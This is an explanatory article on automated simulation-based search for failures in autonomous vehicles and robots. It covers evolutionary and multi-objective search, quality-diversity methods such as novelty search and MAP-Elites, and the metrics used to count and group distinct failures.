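# Automated Search for Failures in Simulated Robots and Autonomous Vehicles: Diversity-Driven and Model-Guided Methods

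## What a simulated test is and why failures must be searched for

Simulation-based testing runs the software that controls a car or robot inside a computer model of the world to find, before deployment, situations in which the software fails. Developers rely on it because tests with real vehicles are expensive and provoking a failure on a real road can hurt someone. Researchers in software engineering and robotics have automated much of the work, so that a program picks the situations, runs them and uses the results to pick more. They disagree about how the program should pick. A single run can take minutes and the possible situations are practically unlimited, so the choice of method largely determines which failures a team finds in the time it has.

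The software being tested is called the system under test. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe the usual driving system as a chain of four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), perception extracts lanes and obstacles from the data, planning computes a path, and control issues the steering and braking commands. Some systems replace the last three modules with one neural network that maps sensor data directly to commands. Engineers can measure such a network's prediction error on images it did not see in training, but this does not show whether the car stays in its lane. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore separate this check from system-level testing, in which the network's commands move a simulated car and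 so change what its camera records next. The search for failures uses system-level testing.

### One test from start to finish

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) tests an industrial valet-parking system, which drives a car to a free parking spot without a driver. In each test, a pedestrian walks out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. Three parameters vary: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds after the start). A scenario is one choice of all three values, for example 2.5 m/s, 1.2 m/s and 3 seconds. The car park and the planned path stay the same.

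The testing program passes these numbers to the simulator. Many times a second, the simulator computes the car's lidar readings, sends them to the parking system, receives its commands, and moves the car and the pedestrian accordingly. Each run produces a trace, which is a record of the car's and pedestrian's positions and speeds over time.

The program uses the trace to compute the fitness, a continuous score of how close the run came to failure. The valet-parking test has two fitness functions. One is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at their closest, adjusted so that a pedestrian in front of the car counts as worse than one beside it. The other is the car's speed at that moment. The oracle then uses these scores to decide whether the run passed or failed. In this test, the car must keep a minimum distance from the pedestrian whenever it moves faster than a certain speed.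 If the thresholds are 1 metre and 1 m/s, a run fails when the car comes within 0.6 metres of the pedestrian while moving at 1.8 m/s. The run would have passed if the car had stopped at that distance.

People choose these thresholds, and a different choice gives a different set of failures, so a failure count means little without knowing which oracle was used. Sorokin and colleagues used three oracles for the parking system. The loosest required a speed above 1 m/s at the closest approach, and the two stricter ones required more than 2 m/s and a smaller distance. An oracle can also distinguish failures by cause. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic (2020)*, which repeats a pedestrian test in two commercial-grade simulators, counts a collision or a near miss (a distance of 1 metre or less, for instance) as a critical scenario. It calls a critical scenario a safety violation only if the pedestrian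 detector also missed the person.

The search computes a fitness as well as a verdict because the verdict is the same for a car that passed at 1.1 metres and one that passed at 9 metres, and only the first suggests where a failure might lie. Testers can also choose how to define fitness. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing (2023)* describes an earlier pedestrian study with three fitness functions, one of which measured the certainty of the software's pedestrian detection, and a replication on a parking system that uses only distance and speed.

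*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for scoring requirements more complicated than a distance. The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, such as "two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once". From the formula, the tester can calculate a number called robustness, which is large when the run stays far from a violation and falls below zero when a violation occurs. However, a variable with large numerical values can dominate the score unless the tester rescales it.

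### The problem stated formally

The studies by Sorokin and his various co-authors use nearly the same definition. A testing problem consists of

- a system under test, S;
- a search domain D ⊆ ℝⁿ, where n is the number of parameters and each point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) in D is a scenario;
- a fitness function F: D → ℝᵐ, which gives each scenario m scores;
- an oracle O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1}, with 1 for failure.

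The failures form the set {x ∈ D : O(F(x)) = 1}. A search method also has a budget, which is the number of simulator runs or hours it may use. With a budget of B runs, the method picks B scenarios from D, and each pick may depend on the results of earlier ones.

This is hard because nobody can write F down. The system is a black box, so one learns F(x) only by running x. Formal verification, which proves that no failure exists, needs a mathematical model of the system's internals, and Corso and colleagues note that it is often difficult to scale to large problems. O(F(x)) also need not be a fixed value. According to Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, the same scenario can pass once and fail the next time in the same simulator, for example because of small timing differences in the exchange between simulator and driving software.

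### Why trying everything fails

Sorokin and colleagues tested the parking system nearly exhaustively, running every combination of 25 evenly spaced values for each of three parameters. The 25³ = 15,625 runs took about 43 hours, at 10 seconds each. Adding a fourth parameter at the same resolution would increase the time to about 45 days, and a fifth to about three years. Even with three parameters, the grid has gaps. Its values for the pedestrian's starting time are 0.2 seconds apart. A pedestrian moving at 2 m/s covers 40 centimetres in that time, which can be the difference between a collision and a near miss.

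Three parameters is also very few. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests learned controllers on scenarios with 24 parameters for a car that must park and for another that follows a track, and with 47 for the starting pose of a humanoid robot. Trying only two values for each of 47 parameters gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which would take about 45 million years of computing at 10 seconds a run. When the surroundings can change at every time step, as when a pedestrian may speed up or stop, a scenario becomes a sequence of choices, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added step.

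A test's run time depends on the simulator. A high-fidelity simulator models sensors and physics in detail, while a low-fidelity one gives the software the true positions of objects, simplifies the vehicle's motion, or does both.

- CARLA is a high-fidelity driving simulator with realistic camera and lidar data and rigid-body physics.
- BeamNG, whose research version is BeamNG.tech, is a driving simulator with soft-body physics, in which vehicles bend and deform.
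- MuJoCo is a physics engine for jointed bodies in contact with their surroundings, and it runs the humanoid test of Xu and colleagues.
- LIBERO is a collection of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, built on MuJoCo, each with a written instruction.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) gives average times for two driving systems, one that brakes for a pedestrian and one that changes lanes on a motorway. These times include the search program's overhead.

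| Test | Simulator | Fidelity | Time per test | Budget | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | CARLA | high | 30 s | 3 h | 360 |
| Emergency braking | simple kinematic simulator | low | 16 s | 3 h | 663 |
| Lane change | BeamNG.tech | high | 320 s | 6 h | 70 |
| Lane change | CommonRoad | low | 80 s | 6 h | 273 |

The 360 braking tests would cover a grid of only seven values for each of three parameters. The 70 lane-change tests would cover only two values for each of six parameters, and that scenario has more than six. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) reports a similar run time of several minutes for a full simulation.

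How well random sampling of scenarios works depends on how rare failures are. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged scenarios with the fully trained controllers, 12.8% failed on the driving track but only 1.4% in the parking task. At those rates, random sampling with their budget of 50 runs would find about six failures on the track and usually at most one in the parking task.

### Evolutionary search

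The most common alternative to random sampling is an evolutionary or genetic algorithm, which treats scenarios somewhat as a breeder treats animals. It starts with a population of a few dozen scenarios spread over the search domain and runs each one to obtain its fitness. It then repeats a cycle.

The first step is selection. In tournament selection, as *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection (2021)* describes it, the algorithm takes a few scenarios at random and keeps the best one, here the one closest to failure, as a parent. Crossover then mixes two parents. If one parent in the parking test has the values (2.4 m/s, 1.0 m/s, 2.0 s) and the other has (2.8 m/s, 1.4 m/s, 3.0 s), a child might be (2.6 m/s, 1.1 m/s, 2.7 s). Mutation makes a small random change, such as from 2.7 to 2.9 seconds. The simulator runs the children, the fittest scenarios form the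 next population, and the cycle repeats until the search budget runs out.

For the parking system, Sorokin and colleagues used a population of 40 over 50 generations. This took 2,000 runs, about an eighth of the number of points in their grid. The mutation rate was one third, so on average one of the three parameters changed in each child.

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation (2021)* motivates crossover with the assumption that a scenario between two fit scenarios should also be fit. This is plausible if both parents lie near the same group of failures. But if one leads to a collision because the pedestrian appears very late and the other because the car is very fast, the scenario halfway between may be safe. Selection also has a drawback, since a population that breeds from its fittest members tends to gather around the first dangerous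 region it finds.

### Several objectives at once

The parking test scores each run on how close the car comes and how fast it is moving, and these two scores can conflict. For example, the car might come within 0.5 metres at 1.0 m/s in run A, 0.9 metres at 2.5 m/s in run B, and 1.2 metres at 0.8 m/s in run C. Runs A and B are each closer and faster than run C, but neither ranks above the other because A is closer and B is faster.

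The general notion is dominance. By convention one writes every score so that smaller means nearer to failure (speed therefore gets a minus sign). Scenario x dominates x′ if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one:

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x′) for all i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(x′) for some j.

A scenario is Pareto optimal if no other scenario dominates it, and the scores of all Pareto-optimal scenarios form the Pareto front. In the example, A and B are on the front and C is not.

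*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, the algorithm that most driving studies use for this purpose. NSGA-II sorts the population into layers. Scenarios that no other scenario dominates get rank 1. The algorithm sets these aside, gives rank 2 to the scenarios that none of the others remaining dominate, and so on. Within each layer, it computes a crowding distance for each scenario by taking the gap between the scenario's two neighbours on each score, dividing that gap by the score's range, and summing the results. Scenarios at the extremes of a layer get an infinite crowding distance, which protects them.

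In each generation, NSGA-II pools the N parents with their N children and fills the N places of the next population layer by layer, starting with rank 1. When a layer no longer fits, its scenarios with the largest crowding distance get the remaining places. Because the pool includes the parents, a good scenario is not lost by chance, a property called elitism.

The crowding distance spreads the population out by score, not by parameter. Two parking scenarios with quite different speeds and timings can have the same closest distance and the same speed at that point. NSGA-II does little to keep both, although an engineer might want to see both.

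### Three different goals

"Finding failures" can mean more than one task. Some users want a single failure, to show that a requirement does not hold. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, and the search can stop at the first failure. If the search finds none, confidence in the system grows with the amount of testing, but the testing does not prove that the system is safe.

Others want many different failures, ideally one for every underlying defect, so that developers can repair the defects. The search must then continue after the first failure, and finding the same failure again with the car moving 0.01 m/s faster adds almost nothing. This goal requires a rule for grouping failures and deciding when two count as different.

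The remaining goal is to estimate how often the system will fail in use. This requires a probability distribution p(x) over scenarios, a model of how frequently each occurs in the real environment. The quantity of interest is the expectation

P_fail = E[1{x fails}], with x drawn from p,

where 1{x fails} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A scenario that fails every time adds very little to P_fail if it almost never comes up. With the same distribution one can also ask for the most likely failure, the failing x with the highest p(x), which returns an example where P_fail is a rate. According to Corso and colleagues, the search for the most likely failure can use the same kinds of algorithm as falsification, while estimating P_fail when failures are rare calls for special sampling methods.

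The share of a search's tests that fail is not an estimate of P_fail. In the emergency-braking experiment of Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 20% of the tests failed when the search ran everything in CARLA, and 60% failed when it sent some scenarios to the faster simulator. The driving system and the range of scenarios were the same. The percentages reflect how strongly each search concentrated on dangerous scenarios, and they are almost no guide to how often the car would fail on the road.

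There are four approaches to finding many different failures on a limited budget. The first is to seek variety. Humeniuk and colleagues do this by running NSGA-II with two objectives, the severity of a scenario and its difference from a reference scenario. The second is to follow predicted risk. Xu and colleagues score scenarios with a surrogate, a learned model that takes little compute to run, and simulate only those with the highest predicted risk. The third is to combine the two, as INDAGO-Nexus does by adding a failure predictor to a multi-objective search to make the failures more diverse. The fourth is to sample without guidance. The valet-parking study of Sorokin and colleagues supports this approach, since NSGA-II covered the set of failing scenarios no better than random sampling did.

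## What counts as a distinct failure

Researchers tell failures apart by the scenario's parameters, a few chosen features of the run, the recorded movement of the car or robot, or the cause. These criteria can group the same failures differently, so a method that finds the most distinct failures under one criterion may find fewer than other methods under another.

### Distance between scenario parameters

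The rule that needs the least computation compares only the scenarios' parameters. In SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues discard a new scenario when its parameters match those of an earlier one. Xu and colleagues treat two scenarios as the same when every parameter agrees after rounding to four decimal places. Such rules remove only copies, so a failure that differs from an earlier one only because a pedestrian walks at 1.2001 m/s instead of 1.2000 m/s still counts as new.

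A tester can instead compute the distance between two scenarios and merge those closer than a threshold, but the result depends on how the tester encodes the parameters. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced INDAGO, a tool that trains a failure predictor on the log of a controller's training. In its parking task, a scenario consists of the number of the target slot, the car's heading as a fraction of a full turn, 20 entries of 0 or 1 that mark which slots are occupied, and the starting position. Without rescaling, moving the target from slot 1 to slot 20 adds 19 to the distance, while turning the car to face the opposite way adds only 0.5. This encoding also places headings of 0.01 and 0.99 a distance of 0.98 apart, although they point in almost the same direction.

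A similarity threshold can also link dissimilar failures through a chain of similar ones. If speeds within 0.15 m/s of each other count as the same, pedestrians at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0 m/s all join one group, although the slowest and the fastest may cause quite different collisions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups software agents' failures by the similarity of their written descriptions, and for this reason it also checks each group's overall similarity.

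Even a well-scaled distance can mislead, because very different scenarios can produce the same failure. In Biagiola and Tonella's driving task, one genetic search found an average of 42 failing tracks per run. These were spread almost evenly over the groups of similar tracks, with a normalised entropy (defined below) of 98%. The paths the car drove scored only 13%, because it went wrong in much the same way on many different tracks.

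### Cells of a feature map

A feature map is a grid whose axes are interpretable properties of a run, such as the sharpness of a bend. Each failure falls into one cell, and failures in the same cell count as one distinct failure. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) used such a map to rank six test generators at the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop.

The tools had to build roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. They tested two driving systems, BeamNG.AI, which knows the whole road in advance, and Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Each tool had three hours per run, with six runs on BeamNG.AI and five on Dave-2. The organisers described every failure by four features:

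- the number of directions the road covers;
- its maximum curvature;
- the standard deviation of the car's steering angle;
- the car's mean lateral position, which shows how close it drives to the lane margins.

They computed the features only over the 30 metres before and after the failure, since the rest of a long road usually has no part in it. Each feature's range had 10 intervals, so the map had 10⁴ = 10,000 cells. A tool's score for run i was

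|Cᵢ| / |C_A|,

where Cᵢ is the set of cells in which the tool found a failure during that run, and C_A is the set of cells that all the tools filled over all their runs on the same driving system. The organisers averaged this over the runs and added the averages for the two systems. CRAG, a tool that combines road lengths and curvatures systematically, won with 0.222. RIGAA followed with 0.151 and WOGAN with 0.070.

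The denominator contains only what the competitors found, so a score of 0.1 does not mean that a tool found a tenth of all kinds of failure. A new competitor that fills new cells would lower the other tools' scores. Cell boundaries are also arbitrary. Two nearly identical failures count as distinct if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and a difference that none of the four features captures does not affect the count.

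Biagiola and colleagues observed that the scores followed much the same trend as the plain failure counts, and took this as a sign that the tools' failures were quite diverse. The published averages suggest a less flattering explanation. On Dave-2, the six tools found about 73 failures in total, and every tool's score works out at about 0.014 per failure, which fits a total of about 70 filled cells. Nearly every failure therefore had a cell to itself. With 10,000 cells and so few failures, the map could hardly merge anything, and the diversity score was almost a failure count under another name. (This calculation assumes that the published table has the two systems' columns swapped. As printed, WOGAN has its higher score on the system where it averaged 0.4 failures per run, and its lower score where it averaged 22.8. The final totals are the same either way.)

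### Clusters of execution traces

Clustering avoids fixed cells and lets the data determine the groups. The studies that build on INDAGO cluster the execution traces of failed runs, for example the car's position at every time step. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, which introduced INDAGO-Nexus, first apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces each long list of numbers with a shorter one that keeps most of the variation between runs. They then apply k-means, which works as follows:

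1. Place k centres among the traces.
2. Assign each trace to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its traces, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

Each cluster then counts as one "unique failure".

This rule groups failures by what the system did, which is closer to what an engineer cares about, but it compares traces poorly. K-means needs lists of equal length, and runs end at different times, so all three INDAGO-related studies pad the shorter traces with zeros. For the humanoid robot, they record only the height of the torso, and a run ends as a fall when that height leaves the range from 1 to 2. Suppose one robot falls at step 50 and another at step 150. For 100 steps, the second trace has values of at least 1 where the first has zeros, so the distance between them is at least √100 × 1 = 10. Two robots that both fall at step 50, with heights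 that differ by 0.2 at every step, are only √50 × 0.2 ≈ 1.4 apart. The clusters will therefore largely reflect when the robot fell. Because the traces record only height, a forward and a backward fall can have identical traces.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by first translating each trace into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. It then links each failure to those with the most similar sequences and uses an algorithm to find densely linked groups in the resulting network. Two crashes after a cut-in can then match even if one happens four seconds later than the other. The procedure grouped roughly 200 "unique" failures per driving system into about 12 patterns.

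HDBSCAN, another clustering algorithm, groups failures that lie close together and does not need the number of clusters in advance. The user sets the minimum cluster size, and the algorithm can label isolated points as noise. This can hide rare kinds of failure. If the minimum is five and a search finds one kind of failure four times, HDBSCAN may label those failures as noise or merge them into a neighbouring cluster, even though they may be the kind the developers did not know about.

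The available checks of HDBSCAN's settings used language-model failures, so their results may not carry over to robots. In *FailureScope* (2026), the number of first-stage clusters varied only from 7 to 10 when the minimum cluster size changed sixfold. *ProbeLLM* (2026) varied two settings and measured how consistently pairs of failures stayed together. Average consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. The paper's claim that the groups are not sensitive to the settings seems too strong for the lower end of that range.

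### Groups by cause

Grouping failures by cause would be most useful. The oracle in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* begins to do this by checking whether the detector missed the pedestrian. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) aims to sort recordings of robots automatically into groups that explain why failures occur, such as rear-end collisions due to insufficient following distance, rather than groups of recordings that merely look alike.

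People can also assign the groups. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 conflict types from a large American study of human drivers. Annotators watch clips of about ten seconds and mark which conflicts occur in each. Because human labeling is expensive, people labeled only a small part of the data. The team used those labels to train a vision-language model to label more, then trained a cheaper model on the vision-language model's labels.

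Human grouping is costly, and its categories can also hide the causes of failures. Most of the 95 types describe the geometry of an encounter, such as a car turning across another's path. Collisions in which the car failed to detect the other vehicle, misjudged its speed or braked too late would all get the same label. A failure may also have more than one cause. *ProbeAgent* allows a failure to match several cause descriptions or none, whereas clustering and grids put each failure in exactly one cluster or cell.

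### Scoring the groups

Once the failures have groups, failure coverage is the share of known groups in which a method found at least one failure. With k groups,

C = (γ₁ + … + γₖ) / k,

where γᵢ is 1 if the method found a failure in group i and 0 otherwise. "Known" usually means found by at least one of the methods under comparison, so full coverage does not rule out kinds of failure that every method missed.

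Normalised entropy measures how evenly a method's failures are spread over the groups. If Fᵢ is the number of failures in group i and pᵢ = Fᵢ / (F₁ + … + Fₖ) is its share, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k,

where an empty group contributes zero. H is 0 when all failures are in one group and 1 when every group has the same number.

Suppose that two methods have the same budget and that there are three groups.

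| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Groups covered | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 3 of 3 | 0.11 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 |

A has the higher total and coverage, and B has the higher entropy score. B's failures are split evenly between two groups, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Dividing by log₂ 3, the maximum for three groups, gives a score of about 0.63. A's entropy score is low because 98% of its failures are in group 1.

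If the goal is at least one example of every kind of failure, A is better. The 87 extra failures in group 1 lower A's entropy score, although they don't reduce its coverage of the other groups. Entropy also doesn't measure the number of failures, so a method that found only one in each group would score a perfect 1. A's low score does reflect one weakness, which is that it found only one failure in each of groups 2 and 3. If those two runs failed only because of a timing difference in the simulator, A's coverage drops to one group.

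Total and unique failure counts can favor different tools in practice. In the parking task of Bartlett and colleagues, INDAGO found more failures than INDAGO-Nexus (a median of 14.5 against 10) but fewer unique ones (a median of 5 against 7).

### Choosing the number of clusters

All of these scores depend on k. If a coarser clustering merges groups 1 and 2 in the example, A has 89 failures in one group and 1 in the other, for an entropy of 0.09. B has all 10 of its failures in one group, for an entropy of 0. B had much higher entropy than A with three groups but has lower entropy with two, even though neither method's failures have changed.

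The usual way to choose k is the silhouette score. For each failure, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A failure with a = 1 and b = 4 has a silhouette s of 0.75, and a failure closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own has a negative s. The tester averages s over all failures for each k and prefers the k with the highest average.

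Biagiola and Tonella start at k = 2 clusters and accept a larger k only if it improves on the best silhouette so far by at least 20%. This prevents small random improvements from producing more and more clusters, but it favours coarse groupings. The silhouette cannot exceed 1, so if two clusters score above 0.83, no larger k can be accepted. The rule also never returns a single cluster, even if all the failures are alike.

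Their parking results show how coarse the outcome can be. One baseline covered, on average, exactly 50% of the scenario groups, with an entropy of zero. Zero entropy means that all the failures of a run were in one group, so 50% coverage means that only two groups existed. With two groups, coverage can hardly distinguish ten search methods.

The choice can also be unstable. In one of Bartlett and colleagues' driving configurations, the total number of failures had a median of 31 and an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the runs) of about 6. The number of unique failures had a median of 5 and an interquartile range of 6, larger than the median. This may be because the silhouette rule gave very different values of k in different runs.

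Xu and colleagues avoid choosing a single k in DreamTest by repeating the comparison for every k from 2 to 40. At each k, they use the same clusters for all methods and count the clusters that each method's failures reach, averaged over ten runs. This is safer because a method cannot win through one lucky value of k, and readers can see where the ranking changes. In their driving task, some competitors lead at small k and DreamTest leads at larger k under one of the search algorithms.

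A sweep still does not show which k matches the real kinds of failure. Also, as k approaches the number of failures, each failure gets its own cluster, so counting the clusters a method reached amounts to counting its failures, as happened with the SBFT map. A method that leads only at large k may therefore just have found more failures.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) needs no groups at all. Sorokin and colleagues introduced it in the valet-parking study to measure how well a set of found failures represents the whole failing part of the search domain. They first run the system on a regular grid of scenarios and keep those that fail as the reference set Z. For a method that found the set A, they compute

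CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z ∈ Z} min_{x ∈ A} ‖z − x‖,

which is the average distance from a failing grid point to the nearest failure that the method found. Lower is better.

They illustrate CID with two separate failure regions in a unit square and a grid spacing of 0.1. A few points in each region give a CID of 0.163, many points in one region and none in the other give 0.237, and many points in both give 0.084. The second set has the worst value despite its many failures, because every grid point in the missed region is far from every point in the set.

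CID is the only measure described here that compares a method's results with the failures that exist, as far as the grid reveals them, rather than with those found by rival methods. The grid was slow to run even for the three parking parameters, and a small failure region can go unnoticed in its gaps. Sorokin and colleagues do not recommend CID for larger systems.

CID also gives large regions more weight. Suppose 95 reference points lie in a large region and 5 in a small one. A method that comes within 0.05 of the large region's points on average but misses the small region by 0.5 has a CID of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0725. A method that covers both regions, at average distances of 0.08 and 0.05, has a worse CID of 0.0785. Because CID uses distances between parameters, it also has the problems of scaling.

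### Replayed failures and outdated labels

Even a good grouping rule overcounts discoveries if some of the failures are not new. Learned controllers fail often during training, and the training log records the scenarios in which they fail. INDAGO and its successors can start their search from these scenarios. A search that changes the scenarios only slightly, or not at all, returns failures that the developers already have.

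In one driving experiment, Xu and colleagues found that a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per run on average, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of scenarios that had already failed in the log, and only 3.8 were new. Biagiola and Tonella had also re-run the logged failures without searching for new ones. In the parking task, this produced 31 failures, while their two best searches produced 13 and 27. Re-running therefore ranks first by raw count, but it scores zero by definition under Xu and colleagues' rule, which excludes copies.

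Excluding copies is necessary, but with a tolerance of four decimal places it removes only the most obvious repeats, so Xu and colleagues also cluster the traces of the remaining failures.

Outdated labels are a separate error. A log entry marked "failure" describes the controller at that point in training, and the finished controller may handle the same scenario. The re-runs by Xu and colleagues with the final controllers show how often this happens. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and failure rates.

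| Task | Scenarios re-run | Labels that changed | Failure to pass | Pass to failure | Logged failures that now passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | 20 | about 60% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | 406 | about 59% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | 291 | about 38% |

The share of changed labels looks small because most scenarios pass both times. But in two of the three tasks, more than half of the logged failures did not fail the second time. Researchers who treat the log as the truth would credit a predictor for flagging these scenarios as failures.

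Training cannot explain all the changes. If the controllers had only improved, nearly all changes would be from failure to pass. But for the humanoid, almost as many scenarios changed in one direction as in the other, and in the driving task more changed from pass to failure. Chance probably plays a large part, since both simulators can give different results for the same scenario. Biagiola and Tonella ran each generated scenario ten times in these two tasks and counted it as a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. This is a stronger test than a single re-run, but it takes ten times as many runs.

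### Whether a group is a defect

A sceptic can object that these groups are not defects. Two clusters may come from the same defect. A parking controller that always starts to turn too late may hit the car on the left when it parks from one side and the car on the right when it parks from the other. The paths look different, but one repair would fix both. One cluster may also contain failures caused by different defects. A car can leave the road at a bend because its network misread the camera image or because it entered too fast, and the two paths may be almost identical.

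The objection is sound, and Xu and colleagues concede that new scenarios and behavioural clusters are only proxies for distinct faults and root causes. "7 unique failures" therefore can't be read as seven defects. The objection matters less when comparing two methods under the same clustering, provided the errors affect both about equally, but they may not. A method whose humanoid robots fall at many different times will produce more clusters than one whose robots fall early in many different ways. For this reason, a lead that holds under several grouping rules is much better evidence than a large lead under one.

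Developers could test directly whether clusters have different causes by correcting the system using the failures in one cluster and then re-running all of the clusters. If a second cluster also disappears, the two probably shared a cause, and if part of the first remains, it probably contained more than one cause. Biagiola and Tonella did something similar when they continued training their controllers on the failures they had found. The controllers learned to handle all of them, which shows that the scenarios were solvable. But they trained on each method's failures together, so the result doesn't show which ones had a common cause. Even testing one cluster at a time would be hard to interpret for learned controllers, because further training changes the whole network and may remove an unrelated failure or introduce a new one.

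## The case for searching for variety

A developer learns little more from a hundred versions of the same collision than from one or two, but a varied set of failures may reveal many causes. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this reason that testers of learned controllers should look for informative and diverse faults instead of as many failures as possible. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, make the same case for driving software, where each redundant failure takes simulator time and then an engineer's time.

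Searching for the single worst scenario can be just as uninformative. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that assists a person steering it with a joystick. The worst case is a person who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen. They wanted to know how noisy the person's input can be, and how close together two objects can be, before the robot fails. Answering these questions requires finding failures under a range of conditions.

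A search that rewards difference can also keep exploring when the fitness score gives no guidance or misleads it. A pass/fail verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failure, as Mazouni and colleagues point out, so a search has no gradient to follow when nearly every scenario passes. Researchers call a problem deceptive when a continuous fitness score misleads the search. For example, a maze robot scored by its straight-line distance to the exit does well in a dead end next to the exit, and every step back out lowers its score.

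This second argument is stronger for a robot that either picks up the bowl or doesn't than for driving tests, where the search can often use the distance to a pedestrian to measure how close a test came to a collision.

### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, drops the fitness function altogether. The tester defines a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what the system did in a run, such as where the car stopped and how fast it had been going. Each generation then has four steps:

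1. Run every scenario in the population and compute its descriptor.
2. Score each scenario by how far its descriptor lies from its nearest neighbours in the population and the archive.
3. Breed the next population from the highest-scoring scenarios.
4. Add some scenarios to the archive, so that later generations get little credit for behaving the same way.

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), the score is

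ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(b(x), b(vᵢ)),

where b(x) is the descriptor of scenario x and v₁, …, vₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Suppose the descriptor is the car's final distance from the lane centre, k is 2, and the archive holds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 metres. A run that ends at 0.25 metres scores (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. A run that ends at 1.0 metre scores (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 and becomes a parent, whether or not the car left its lane. A common choice for k is 15, which also gave the best results on the medium and hard mazes in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017).

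The tester uses the oracle only to pick out failures from the finished runs, not to guide the selection. The method therefore relies on unusual behaviour often being faulty. This can go wrong when a system has endless harmless ways to behave differently. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

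### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the fitness function but compares each scenario only with similar ones. It is the best-known algorithm for quality diversity, the search for the most severe example of each type of behaviour. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in detail. The tester chooses a quality f(x), here the severity of the run, and a few features b(x). The features form a grid of cells, like the feature map of the SBFT competition. The archive stores at most one scenario per cell, called the elite.

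1. Run a batch of random scenarios and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several match the same cell, keep the most severe.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its elite.
3. Run the copy and compute its severity and features.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is more severe than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

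The aim is to maximise the sum of f over all filled cells, which researchers call the QD-score.

A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a mild failure that an ordinary genetic algorithm would have dropped early can lead to a severe one elsewhere in the grid. Mouret and Clune count this among the method's main advantages. They also explain that the search has to be indirect because the tester can't set features in advance and go through the grid cell by cell. The car's stopping position, for example, depends on how the system reacts.

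A cell may still be empty when the search ends because no scenario produces that combination of features, or because the search missed the scenarios that do, so an empty cell is not evidence that the system is safe there.

### CMA-MAE

Basic MAP-Elites adds the same kind of random noise in every direction. CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser, learns which directions lead to higher-ranking scenarios. It draws a batch of scenarios from a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, ranks them, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, and stretches it along the directions in which they lie. On its own, CMA-ES converges on one severe failure.

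An earlier combination of the two methods, CMA-ME, ranks scenarios by how much they improve the archive. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) shows why this makes the search leave good regions too early. Suppose a cell's elite has quality 0.3 and the search finds a scenario of quality 99 for the same cell. The improvement is 98.7, so the search moves towards it. If the next scenario in that cell has quality 100, the improvement is only 1, and the search moves away from the best scenario it has found.

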